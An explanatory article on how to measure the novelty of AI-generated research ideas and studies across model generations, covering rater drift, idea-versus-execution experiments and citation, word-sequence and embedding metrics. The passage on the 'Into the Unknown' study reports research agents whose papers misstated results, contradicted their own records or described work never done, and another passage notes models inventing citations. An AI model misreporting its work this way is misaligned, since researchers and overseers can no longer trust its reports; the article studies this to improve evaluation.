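# Measuring the novelty of AI-generated research across model generations

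## What novelty in research is, and what a trend across AI models could show

The novelty of a piece of research is how far it departs from the work published by a stated date. Journal editors and funders have long judged the novelty of human research. AI systems now also propose research ideas, run experiments and write papers, and the people who build or study these systems ask raters to score the results, often for novelty among other things. A model generation is a set of AI models released at about the same time and level of ability, and some of the scores rise from one generation to the next. Newer models may be producing more original work, but the rise may also come from a change in the raters, the topics or the earlier papers that the raters knew about. The scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

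### Research agents and what they produce

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of AI capabilities and risks by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, defines a large language model as an AI model trained on large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as generating, translating or summarising it. A model on its own answers a request for a research idea from what it learned in training. Systems that do research usually add a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, search and a sequence of steps. A research agent is a model together with its scaffold. The scaffold matters a lot because a model with a search tool can look up each of its ideas and drop those already published, and so will produce a different list than it would without the tool. According to the same report, scientific advances made with AI often depend less on how powerful the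 latest models are than on how developers fit the system together.

The AI Scientist is a research agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI. According to The Brighter Side of News' *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation*, the agent generates ideas, plans and runs experiments (sometimes with code it writes itself), and drafts a conference-style paper with citations from a literature database. An automated reviewer then scores the paper. The agent's developers submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and the workshop's reviewers scored one above the average threshold for acceptance. People had picked the three from a larger set of papers, and none met the standard of the main conference.

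Reviewers at an AI conference in April 2025 also accepted three of four papers written, with varying amounts of human help, by Carl, an agent from the company Autoscience Institute, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026). By late 2026 the volume was much larger. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a preprint by Rehaan Ahmad and colleagues in which agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, with code and data, in twelve weeks. In mathematics, IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind system used Lean, a program that formally checks proofs, to solve nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, two of which had stood for 56 years.

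Raters may judge either an idea, which is a proposal nobody has carried out, or an executed study, which is a proposal that a person or an agent has carried out and written up with its results. AI and human work can rank differently depending on which one raters judge. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) cites a pair of studies in which raters found AI ideas more novel than experts' ideas, but the AI ideas scored lower than the human ones after execution.

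### Novelty depends on a corpus and a date

Novelty is a relation between an output, a reference corpus (the earlier work a judge compares it against) and an as-of date (when the corpus closes for that judgment). Suppose an agent proposes that lettuce watered at dusk keeps longer after harvest than lettuce watered at dawn. To decide whether this is new, a judge has to check whether someone has already published it, so the answer depends on which publications the judge consults and how recent they are. In principle, a later as-of date can only lower an output's novelty, so the same proposal may be new as of 2024 but not as of 2026, because papers are added to the record and hardly ever removed.

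Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, used this dependence to test automated novelty checks. They had a language model reword 95 conference papers that first appeared after March 2026 into 380 proposals that looked new, then ran the checks on the proposals under two conditions. When the reference pool included the original paper, a good check should reject the proposal as a copy. When the researchers had removed the original, a good check should pass the same proposal as novel.

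In practice the corpus is always a sample. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) used a system to produce scientific laws and judged each law against roughly 66 to 71 papers retrieved by a search tool, because comparing it with the field's full literature was impractical. "Novel" in the paper's results means novel relative to those papers. If the one earlier study of evening watering were missing from such a set, the lettuce proposal would look new.

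Novelty also comes in degrees. Few definitions require every element of an idea to be new. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) counts an unseen combination of known elements as novel, as well as a known element in a new context. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026), a test of machine-generated research ideas, rates the novelty of the problem from 1 to 5, using written descriptions. A 1 means that earlier literature has already posed and largely solved the problem, a 3 means that the problem takes a meaningful new angle but stays close to established lines of research, and a 5 means that its formulation opens a new research area. The novelty of the method is a separate question, so a proposal that applies a new method to an old problem can score low for its problem and high for its method. Liu and colleagues go further and assess each claim in a proposal separately, arguing that most papers, including highly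 novel ones, are not new in every contribution they make.

### New, correct and important

Novel work need not be good. In the lettuce example, if no earlier paper has tested the proposal and a grower's trial shows that the dusk-watered heads wilt just as fast, the proposal was new but wrong. If the agent narrows the proposal to a single variety in blue pots, and the trial finds a real difference of twenty minutes in shelf life, the finding is correct and almost certainly new, since nobody had a reason to look, but it is trivial. If the effect is large and growers would pay to know about it, but a horticulture journal printed it in 1987, the proposal is sound and useful but not novel, whether or not the agent's search found the article.

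Real AI-generated research also shows that an idea can be new without being correct or useful. The AI Scientist's workshop paper reported that a promising technique did not improve how neural networks learn. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four attempts at autonomous research, three of which failed during implementation or evaluation. In physics, IO+ describes an 83-page preprint in which Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who worked extensively with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, proposes a new approach to quantum gravity. Another physicist, Jonathan Oppenheim, has pointed to problems that the AI introduced, so a reader can accept that the approach is new and still doubt that it is right. Lean can verify the reasoning in the Erdős proofs, but it cannot determine whether an older paper contains the same proof or how much other mathematicians will do with it.

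In Ahmad and colleagues' preprint, two of Google's Gemini models rated 202 of the agents' studies and a matched set of human preprints on a 10-point scale, without seeing author information. Maier reports that the agents' papers scored 2.01 points higher on experimental rigour, while the human papers scored 0.39 higher on novelty and 0.30 higher on significance. The 0.39-point gap is weak evidence that people do more novel work, because the judges saw only text, and all 21 text-only judge set-ups tested elsewhere in the preprint failed a simple check with scrambled words. A single "quality" score would have hidden the human papers' lead in novelty behind the agents' much larger lead in rigour.

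Innovation is research that is novel, correct and of consequence to its field. Innovative capacity is a system's ability to produce innovation repeatedly, on problems for which nobody prepared it. One good result, even a famous one, is at most an innovation and does not establish innovative capacity. Consequence takes the longest to establish. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) recalls "sleeping beauties", papers whose field recognised them only after a long delay. Raters can judge novelty in the week an idea appears, which is one reason evaluators rely on it, but *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) warns that automated novelty scores can reward ideas that merely sound original. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) raises a worse possibility, that developers who tune their agents to an unreliable measure could end up with agents that are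 good at producing ideas that look novel.

### Boden's two distinctions

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) divided new ideas in two ways. The first is by who the idea is new to. A psychologically novel, or P-creative, idea is new to the person who generated it, even if others had it before. A historically novel, or H-creative, idea is one that nobody had before. A student who independently works out the 1987 lettuce result has had a P-creative idea but not an H-creative one.

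Comparing an idea with a reference corpus of published work is a practical way to approximate historical novelty. Psychological novelty is hard to establish for a language model, because the idea may have been in its training text and developers disclose little about that text. This complicates any comparison between model generations, since a newer model has usually learned from later documents. If a paper came out after the older model was trained but before the newer one was, the older model can only rediscover the paper's idea, while the newer one may be repeating it. A rater who did not know the paper could not tell the difference from the outputs.

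Boden's second distinction is between three ways an idea can depart from earlier ones. Combination joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploration works within the rules of an accepted style of thinking to find what they allow. Transformation changes one of those rules. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring structure for benzene. Friedrich von Kekulé dropped that assumption, which made aromatic chemistry possible. Boden did not rank exploration low; she thought it accounted for most of the historically new work that professional scientists do. She also saw no sharp line between small and large changes to a rule.

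She also observed that a computer can endlessly produce new combinations of stored concepts, but that producing valuable ones is difficult. In 2009 she attributed this difficulty to computers lacking the rich store of knowledge that people draw on. Language models have probably narrowed that gap considerably, but her observation still explains why novelty alone is a low bar.

An average novelty score does not distinguish between these kinds of novelty, so it could rise through better exploration of known ground without any transformation. The agents in Ahmad and colleagues' preprint mostly stayed on known ground, at least in continual learning (the study of how models can keep learning without losing what they learned earlier). Maier reports that 20 percent of the agents' 125 core studies on the subject introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with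 90 percent of 166 human papers. The human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which select for such contributions, so the true gap is likely smaller. Still, in most of their studies, the agents diagnosed a problem in a test environment they had built themselves and proposed no solution.

### One comparison and a series of models

A comparison of agents with people, like the one with the Gemini judges, measures the difference between them at one point in time. Because the same judges read both sets of papers, any general harshness lowers both averages and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. A preference for machine-written prose would not cancel out, since it favours the agents' papers. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) could therefore report the result in its headline without accounting for how strict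 the judges were in general.

Following a series of models over the years requires comparing scores from separate occasions. Each year brings its own raters, its own literature and often its own scaffold, and the effects of these differences no longer cancel out automatically. Evaluators may therefore repeat a sound comparison every year and still have no sound trend. Drift is a change in scores that comes from the raters, the tasks or the corpus rather than from the work rated. Measuring each model's distance from human researchers doesn't help much. If agents trailed people by 0.39 points one year and by less the next, the agents might have improved, the human papers might have become more routine, or more of those papers might have been written with undisclosed help from AI.

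*Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LiveIdeaBench, a benchmark that gives more than 40 models a single scientific keyword at a time and scores their ideas for originality separately from feasibility and clarity. The judges are language models sampled from the ten strongest on another leaderboard. This is a reasonable way to rank models at a given time, but it is less suited to measuring a trend across model generations, because the panel is meant to change as stronger models arrive and scores from different years would then come from different sets of judges.

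The developers of The AI Scientist report that the quality of its papers rose with the release date of the underlying model, according to The Brighter Side of News. The correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.00001). But quality can rise through better code and clearer writing without any increase in novelty, so the trend may not reflect more novel research.

### An invented case: models A and B

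In this invented example, a team gives an older model, A, a list of research topics, and a panel of experts rates the novelty of its ideas from 1 to 10, giving an average of 5.0. The next year, the team gives the same topics to a newer model, B, and a new panel gives its ideas an average of 5.9. What accounts for the gain of 0.9?

Model B's ideas may depart further from the literature, but the gain could have other causes. The second panel may be more generous than the first, or may know the older papers less well and so mistake rediscoveries for new ideas. Model B may write more persuasive proposals around ideas of the same kind. Its scaffold may include a literature search that model A lacked, in which case part of the gain comes from the software around the model. The true gain could also be larger than the invented 0.9. A year of new publications has enlarged the corpus, so model B faced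 a harder test than model A, and a stricter second panel would have hidden some of a real improvement.

Even if the ideas accounted for the whole difference between the two invented averages, 5.0 and 5.9, that difference could come from many slightly fresher combinations or from a few proposals that change how people see a problem. The average would be the same in both cases. The averages also don't show whether any of the ideas are correct.

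## Choosing what to judge: ideas or executed studies

The invented averages of 5.0 for model A and 5.9 for model B are ratings of ideas that nobody had carried out. The team could instead have paid people to carry them out, or let the models do so, and asked the panel to rate the finished papers. The team has to make this choice first because it determines whether a later rise in the scores would reflect a change in the ideas or in the finished papers. It also determines most of the budget, since an expert can rate a proposal in about half an hour, whereas carrying it out takes a person weeks and can take an agent days.

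### Rating ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran a large blind comparison of ideas from experts and from a language model. They recruited 49 researchers in natural-language processing, the field that builds software to handle human language, and paid each $300 to write one idea within ten days. The writers of the five highest-scoring ideas each received another $1,000. The AI-generated ideas came from an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every idea concerned prompting (wording or sequencing requests so that a language model answers better), because researchers can test such ideas without much hardware.

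The agent searched the literature on a topic, generated 4,000 short candidate ideas, dropped near-duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. The researchers had tested the ranking method on pairs of conference submissions, one accepted and one rejected, and it picked the accepted paper in 71.4 percent of pairs. Reviewers then saw 49 ideas from the experts, the 49 that the agent had ranked highest, and 49 that Si had picked by hand from the agent's output. The two AI sets shared 17 ideas.

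Differences in topic and writing style could both have biased the comparison. A model choosing its own topics might pick safer ones than people do, and the scores could then reflect the topics rather than the ideas. So each expert chose from a list of seven topics, and the agent supplied an idea on the same topic. The experts and the agent also filled in the same template, with fields for the problem, the motivation, the method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and Si checked by hand that the experts' ideas had lost no content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. However, the AI proposals were longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902, which gave their reviewers more detail to judge.

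The 79 reviewers wrote 298 blind reviews, two to four for each idea, and scored novelty from 1 to 10. The experts' ideas averaged 4.84, the agent's top-ranked ideas 5.64 and the hand-picked ones 5.81. The AI ideas still scored higher for novelty when the researchers counted each idea once instead of each review, and when they compared only scores that the same reviewer had given to both kinds of idea, which removes the effect of lenient and harsh reviewers. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 and 6.44, against 6.61 for the experts), but chance could explain a difference of that size. Reviewers did not find the agent's top-ranked ideas clearly better overall, scoring them 4.85 against 4.68 for the experts' ideas.

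The 49 experts each submitted one idea, probably not their best. Thirty-seven thought of it on the spot, and on average the experts placed their idea in the top 43 percent of their own past ideas. The agent generated 4,000 candidates per topic. Only about 200 of these were distinct, and each new batch contained fewer new ideas than the last, but that still left about 1,400 distinct ideas across the seven topics. The ranker chose 49 of these. The agent's average therefore describes the proposals its ranker rated highest, and a typical proposal may have been duller.

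If model B is allowed to generate ten times as many candidates as model A before choosing which to submit, its score could rise without any change in the kind of idea it usually generates. The team should use the same number of candidates and the same selection method for both models, or describe the result as a comparison of two whole systems.

Ratings of this kind are cheap. Si and colleagues paid $25 per review, or about $57 for each of the 130 distinct ideas. A team comparing two models has no human writers to pay, so it could rate 100 ideas from each for under $12,000. But reviewers have only a plan to judge. Their overall scores in this study correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and excitement (0.85), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). A proposal that promises a lot could therefore score well even if a reviewer doubted that anyone could carry it out.

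### What happened when people carried out the ideas

In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 researchers to turn ideas from the same collection into studies. Each participant named the topics they preferred and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing whether a person or the agent had written it. Random assignment kept participants from choosing the ideas that looked most promising. Of the 43, 19 carried out an expert's idea and 24 carried out one of the agent's.

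The participants had three months and spent an average of 103 hours each writing code, running experiments and producing a paper of at least four pages. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method, and the researchers checked every change. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and their code. The review form closely matched the one from the earlier study, so each idea had scores from before and after execution.

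| Average score, 1 to 10 | Experts' ideas: before | After | Change | AI ideas: before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

(The changes come from the unrounded scores. "Effectiveness" before execution is the reviewers' guess at how well the method would work.)

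The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than those of the experts' ideas on all four measures. A generally harsher second panel would not explain the fall in novelty, because it would also have marked down the experts' ideas, whose novelty score barely moved. The second form told reviewers to count anything published before December 2024 as existing work, a date some months after the first panel had rated the ideas, but this applied to both groups and so would not explain the fall either. The experts' ideas served as a control, and a team that compares two models needs something similar.

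After execution, the experts' ideas scored higher on every measure. This reversal is less certain than the fall in the AI ideas' scores, because chance could explain all four final differences when each project is counted once. For novelty, the experts' ideas scored 4.90 and the AI ideas 4.73, a gap far too small for 43 projects to establish. The experiment shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it leaves open whether the experts' ideas were better.

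The idea scores also did not predict which individual ideas would score well after execution. The correlation between novelty scores before and after execution was −0.02 for the AI ideas and −0.08 for the experts' ideas. With only 24 AI ideas, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.4, so a moderate link remains possible. But these data don't support using idea scores as a substitute for executing the ideas.

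### What reviewers saw only after execution

Reviewers of the unexecuted ideas often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea for reducing bias would make a solid paper at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but added that their success was "pretty hard to predict". After execution, nearly all reviewers took the measured performance into account. They found, for instance, that an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did little better than a basic request for empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, unusual choices of metric and heavy computing requirements, which almost nobody had raised when reading the proposals.

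Some AI ideas appealed to reviewers partly because of plans that the participants lacked the resources to carry out. Six of the 24 AI ideas called for human experts or native speakers to rate a large set of outputs, and the participants replaced these raters with automatic scoring. None of the 19 ideas from experts needed that change. For one of the six, a reviewer had praised the planned analysis with native speakers as a possible major contribution. When Si and colleagues removed all six from the data, scores still fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the experts' ideas, so the lost human evaluations account for only a small part of the larger fall. Another AI idea called for a dataset that does not exist.

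The drop in novelty scores is harder to explain, because the methods had stayed the same and a disappointing result doesn't make an idea more similar to earlier publications. One likely reason is that the form defined novelty as both being different from existing work and bringing "fresh insights", and a reviewer could fairly decide that a method with no effect had brought no insight. Another possibility is that a method which sounded unusual in a proposal looked familiar once someone had written the code. Only in the second case would the lower score be a more accurate measure of how much the idea differs from published work. This experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, but a new one could if reviewers were asked about insight and overlap with earlier papers separately.

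Executing an idea cost roughly fifty times as much as rating one. Participants were paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, about $2,660 on average, and reviews added about $210 per project, for a total of roughly $2,870 before computing costs. The researchers also had to recruit 66 people to get 43 finished projects. These were cheap studies by the standards of most sciences, because the ideas had been chosen so that one person could carry them out in three months without a laboratory.

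Both experiments used ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. The loss of 1.05 points was measured on one agent from 2024 working on prompting, so the team with models A and B should not subtract it from their scores. The studies are more useful for their design, which shows how to rate the same ideas twice and what to hold constant.

### Studies that agents carry out themselves

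By 2026, agents could do much of the work that the 43 participants had done. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* with what they call shadow evaluations. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to review the agent's work. The agent cannot have learned the answer in training and cannot find it online, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question.

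The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One studied the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other looked for a way to detect when the data given to a tabular model no longer resemble the data it started from. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional credit for processors and full web access. It did all the engineering except for one bug that the researchers had to fix, and it reviewed the literature well enough to impress the authors.

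The authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The personas paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality, its best mark. The other scored 2 out of 4, and none of its other marks was higher. The originality scores alone would have made the papers look respectable. But one reviewer found the experimental choices "bizarre", and the other objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few that failed.

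In both runs, the authors found the agent's first hypotheses reasonable, interesting and close to their own early approaches. The agent then tested them on small, hand-picked or synthetic data, dropped them when the results were disappointing, and moved to something safer. In the personas run, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. David Africa, one of the personas authors, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". A panel that had read only the opening proposals would probably have rated them well above the final papers. Si and colleagues measured a similar kind of gap, but it arose differently, because their participants had to keep the proposed method, while this agent could abandon its best ideas.

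Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit, and that the co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgment. But the agent's own automated reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, and a repeat of the table-data study with another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in its own scaffold also produced a weak paper with similar faults. The two rejections are therefore fairly reliable, but they are little evidence of how often agents would fail on other questions.

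*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers, in fields from plasma physics to quantum computing. They also set the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups, with access to the original paper, its code and its data. To pass, each of the 135 submissions had to be honest and complete, and to meet the scientist's standard for success.

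No submission passed on all three, and 114 failed on honesty. In 90 submissions the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the paper described work the agent had not done (a submission could have more than one fault). A reader who saw only the paper would have missed much of this. Anyone who rates executed studies for novelty should therefore collect the code and logs along with the text, and first check that the agent executed the studies.

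The zero should be read with care, because missing a single condition was enough to fail a submission. A required file or record, such as a plan dated before the experiments, was missing in 128 cases, and a good study could have that fault. The 83 submissions that missed the scientific targets are stronger evidence of weak science, though no such failure was recorded for the other 52.

The agents also differed in their partial scores. Claude Opus 4.8 met 60 percent of the conditions specific to the scientists' proposals, Opus 5 met 67 percent and Opus 5.5 met 80 percent. The three models worked on the same 15 problems under the same grading, so the gain is close to like-for-like, although Anthropic's scaffold may have changed between runs. The gain is in carrying out other people's ideas, because the scientists supplied the directions and an agent could score well without proposing a new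 one.

The grader was a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. To check it, Lee and colleagues gave each scientist three anonymous submissions to review. The grader's judgments agreed with all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether a submission had achieved the goal of the follow-up. The conditions covered 89 percent of the criticisms about scientific quality and impact, and the grader's judgments agreed with 69 percent of those covered. In one case, the grader gave a paper credit for comparing its method with earlier ones, while the scientist complained that the paper summarised this work without showing how it had motivated the new method. GPT-6 Astra also came first among the nine agents, but the scientists reviewed none of its submissions, so its lead is less certain than the other results.

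In the study by Rehaan Ahmad and colleagues, which had 936 agents and 936 papers, the agents made more of the choices themselves. The 35 laboratories were real research groups that ran agents. People set the topics, hardware and budgets, but Maier reports that they were not supposed to write code, debug or edit the papers. The agents formed the hypotheses and designed the experiments.

The Russian technology site iXBT gives the Gemini judges' average scores in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). The agents' papers scored higher than the human preprints for experimental rigour (9.02 to 7.00) and for how well the evidence supported the claims (9.32 to 7.23), but lower for novelty (7.05 to 7.45).

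That gap in novelty is much smaller than the gap in new contributions in continual learning (20 percent for the AI papers against 90 percent for the human ones). Conferences had already selected the human papers, which may explain part of the larger gap. Even so, the contrast suggests that asking a plain question, such as whether a paper introduces a new method, can reveal a difference that doesn't show up in an average rating.

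Running the experiments gave this study much better evidence about rigour than about novelty. The agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them. Reviewers at a journal founded by one of the laboratories also reran experiments, but rerunning an experiment cannot show that the idea is new. The need for checkable results may even have reduced novelty, since most experiments used language models small enough for anyone to run.

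### When to pay for execution

If the same experts rate ideas from models A and B together and prefer model B's, the team can say that experts find the newer model's written proposals more novel. This comparison is enough for choosing a brainstorming tool and cheap enough to repeat every year, but it does not show that model B would produce more novel research, let alone innovation. In the Stanford experiments, the AI ideas that people later carried out had initially scored 0.87 points higher for novelty than the experts' ideas. That lead, almost the same size as the hypothetical gain of 0.9, disappeared after execution.

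The invented gain need not go the same way. What matters is whether one model's ideas lose more than the other's:

gain after execution = gain in idea scores + (change for model B − change for model A)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both models' idea scores fall by 1.0 point when people carry the ideas out. The gain from model A to model B stays at 0.9. If model A's scores fall by 0.5 and model B's by 1.3, the gain shrinks to 0.1. Idea scores alone cannot distinguish these cases, and a model that has become better at writing attractive proposals would tend to produce the second.

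Evaluators should rate ideas in every round, and have the studies executed before making any claim about research or any decision that depends on such a claim. A flat idea score is not a good reason to postpone execution indefinitely, because the correlations between idea scores and scores for executed work are near zero, so executed work could improve while the proposals score the same.

The ideas to be executed should be sampled at random, with equal numbers from each model and the same mix of topics. They should not be chosen for their high ratings, because some of those ratings are lucky and would drop on a second reading regardless of how the experiments turned out. The people executing the ideas should not know which model wrote them, and one panel should rate all the finished papers, using the same as-of date as the original ratings. Failed projects should be counted too. Si and colleagues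 excluded one idea that was too vague to carry out, which did little harm among 43, but if model B produced vague ideas more often than model A, excluding them would make model B look better than it is.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference *d* between two models at the usual 5 percent significance level, a study needs about 15.7 × *s*² / *d*² projects from each model, where *s* is the standard deviation of the project scores. In the 2024 ratings, the standard deviation across the ideas in a set was about 1.3. If executed projects vary as much, detecting the invented gain of 0.9 would take about 33 projects from each model. At the Stanford rates, those 66 projects would cost about $190,000, not counting computing costs, while rating just the 66 ideas would cost under $4,000. Detecting half that gain would take four times as many projects. A pilot with 12 projects from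 each model could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.5 points or more, though it might still show that one model's ideas keep failing for the same reason.

Agents save time but not always money. The runs with Claude Opus 4.8 used less than half of their $3,000, while those with GPT-5.6 Sol spent the full amount in just over two days. That $3,000 is slightly more than the average participant earned for a whole project. If the team uses agents and wants to compare ideas, a single agent should carry out both models' proposals. Otherwise, model B could win because it programs better. If the team wants to compare the models as researchers, each should carry out its own ideas, but the result will depend on both the quality of the ideas and the skill of the execution. In either case, someone has to check the code and logs before the panel reads the papers.

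## Comparing the output with earlier work, later work and other outputs

Experts can rate a proposal as new because nobody on the panel has read the article it repeats. Several measures avoid this weakness by comparing an output's citations or text with a large collection of papers. They cost little to run, and a team can rerun them on stored outputs years later with the same reference corpus and as-of date, which makes them attractive for comparing model generations. But each measures something narrower than novelty, so a newer model can score higher without producing more novel ideas.

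### Unusual combinations of cited journals

Some measures need only a paper's reference list. They assume that a paper whose sources rarely appear together probably joins ideas that people rarely join. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Brian Uzzi and colleagues took every pair of journals that a paper cites and compared how often the pair occurs across the scientific record with how often it would occur by chance. To estimate chance, they repeatedly shuffled the citations among papers, keeping the number and age of each paper's references the same. The score of a pair is:

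z = (observed count − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation of the count after shuffling

Two heart-disease journals appear together far more often than chance predicts, so their z score is high. A heart-disease journal and a bridge-engineering journal would probably have a negative z score. A paper counts as novel if its most unusual pairs, those with the lowest tenth of its z scores, appear together less often than chance predicts. Uzzi and colleagues found that papers combining mostly conventional pairs with a few unusual ones were more likely to become highly cited.

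Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan, in *Bias Against Novelty in Science* (2017), counted only pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Each first-time pair adds 1 − *s* to the paper's score, where *s* measures how similar the two journals are, based on the other journals that authors cite alongside each of them, so a pair of very different journals adds nearly 1. Papers that were highly novel by this measure took longer to collect citations, so early citation counts undervalue them.

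Both measures are coarse. An author may cite a distant journal for a statistical formula that has nothing to do with the idea, or publish a startling result while citing only the usual journals. In AI output, the reference list is an even less reliable sign of where the idea came from. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked language models for research proposals with citations, and the models typically cited a few famous papers. The article also reports an earlier finding that 78 to 90 percent of the papers cited by models without a search tool did not exist. Citing an invented article in a real but distant journal could even create a first-time pair.

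A sum over first-time journal pairs also tends to grow with the length of the reference list, because ten different journals make 45 pairs and thirty make 435. If model B's scaffold includes a literature search that model A's lacked, B will probably cite more journals and could score higher with the same ideas as A.

### Unseen word sequences, combined with quality

Other measures detect copied wording. A program splits the text into overlapping sequences of, say, five words and calculates the share that never occurs in the model's training text. "Dusk watering keeps lettuce fresh longer" contains two such sequences, so if the training text contains only the first, the sentence is 50 percent original. As *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) points out, this share is probably an upper limit on the novelty of the meaning. Copied wording nearly always has a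 copied meaning, but the measure can also count a paraphrase of an old idea as original.

Random words would score very well on originality. To prevent this, *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, a paper at ICLR 2026, combines originality with a quality score, both on a scale from 0 to 1, by taking their harmonic mean:

novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

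The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. Nonsense with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 scores 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

The experiments covered story completion, poetry and the creative use of tools, with models whose training text is public. Newer and larger models both scored higher, but for different reasons. OLMo-2 7B was more original than OLMo 7B, an earlier model of the same size, while larger models scored higher mainly because the quality of their output was better. An earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025), gives figures for story completion. The larger of two OLMo models scored 0.766 for quality and the smaller 0.614, while their shares of unseen five-word sequences were almost the same (0.374 and 0.376). The larger model therefore had a higher combined novelty score,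 although its wording was no more original.

A team that uses the measure to follow model generations should therefore report originality and quality separately. Padmakumar and colleagues used sequences of four to six words because nearly all shorter sequences occur in the training text and nearly all longer ones do not. Most importantly, the measure requires access to the training text, which the developers of leading commercial models do not publish. A team could use a corpus of papers instead, but would then measure copied phrasing, which a research agent can easily avoid by restating an old method in new words.

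### Distance in meaning

Embeddings deal with rewording better. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and lower as they diverge, so 1 minus the cosine serves as a distance. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the novelty of an output *y* as its distance from the closest document *d* in the corpus:

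novelty(*y*) = the smallest value of 1 − cos(*y*, *d*) over all documents *d*

In one study, researchers compared outputs from small open models with each model's full training text. Raw similarities are hard to interpret, partly because search tools favour short documents, so they divided each one by the median similarity of new human writing to the same corpus. A result of 1 means the output is about as close to the training text as new human writing typically is. The first SmolLM models scored about 1 when they continued a human text, and came closer to their training text when they wrote without one. Changing the prompt alone can therefore change the score.

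Distance does not distinguish new ideas from mistakes. Davydov and colleagues acknowledge that nonsense is trivially novel by their definition, and in their tests on mathematics and factual questions they counted only correct answers. Research proposals have no answer key, so a large distance may mean that the idea is original, confused or outside the corpus.

Distances also differ between fields, so a distance that is large in one field can be ordinary in another. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, tested a measure that averages an idea's distance from its five nearest earlier abstracts. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen novel paper above a randomly chosen non-novel one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The measure scored 0.856 on machine-learning papers and 0.699 on medical ones. But when the novel papers came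 from medicine and the others from machine learning, it scored 0.362, worse than guessing.

Their alternative, relative neighbour density, compares an idea with its own surroundings:

1. Find the 100 published papers closest to the idea.
2. For the idea, and for each of those 100 papers, calculate the average distance to its own 50 nearest papers.
3. Count how many of the 100 papers have an average no larger than the idea's. The percentage is the score.

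If the idea's average distance is 0.30 and 82 of its 100 neighbours have averages of 0.30 or less, the idea scores 82, which means it lies in a sparser area than most of the work around it. This measure reached 0.820 on the machine-learning papers, 0.765 on the medical ones and 0.795 on the mixture.

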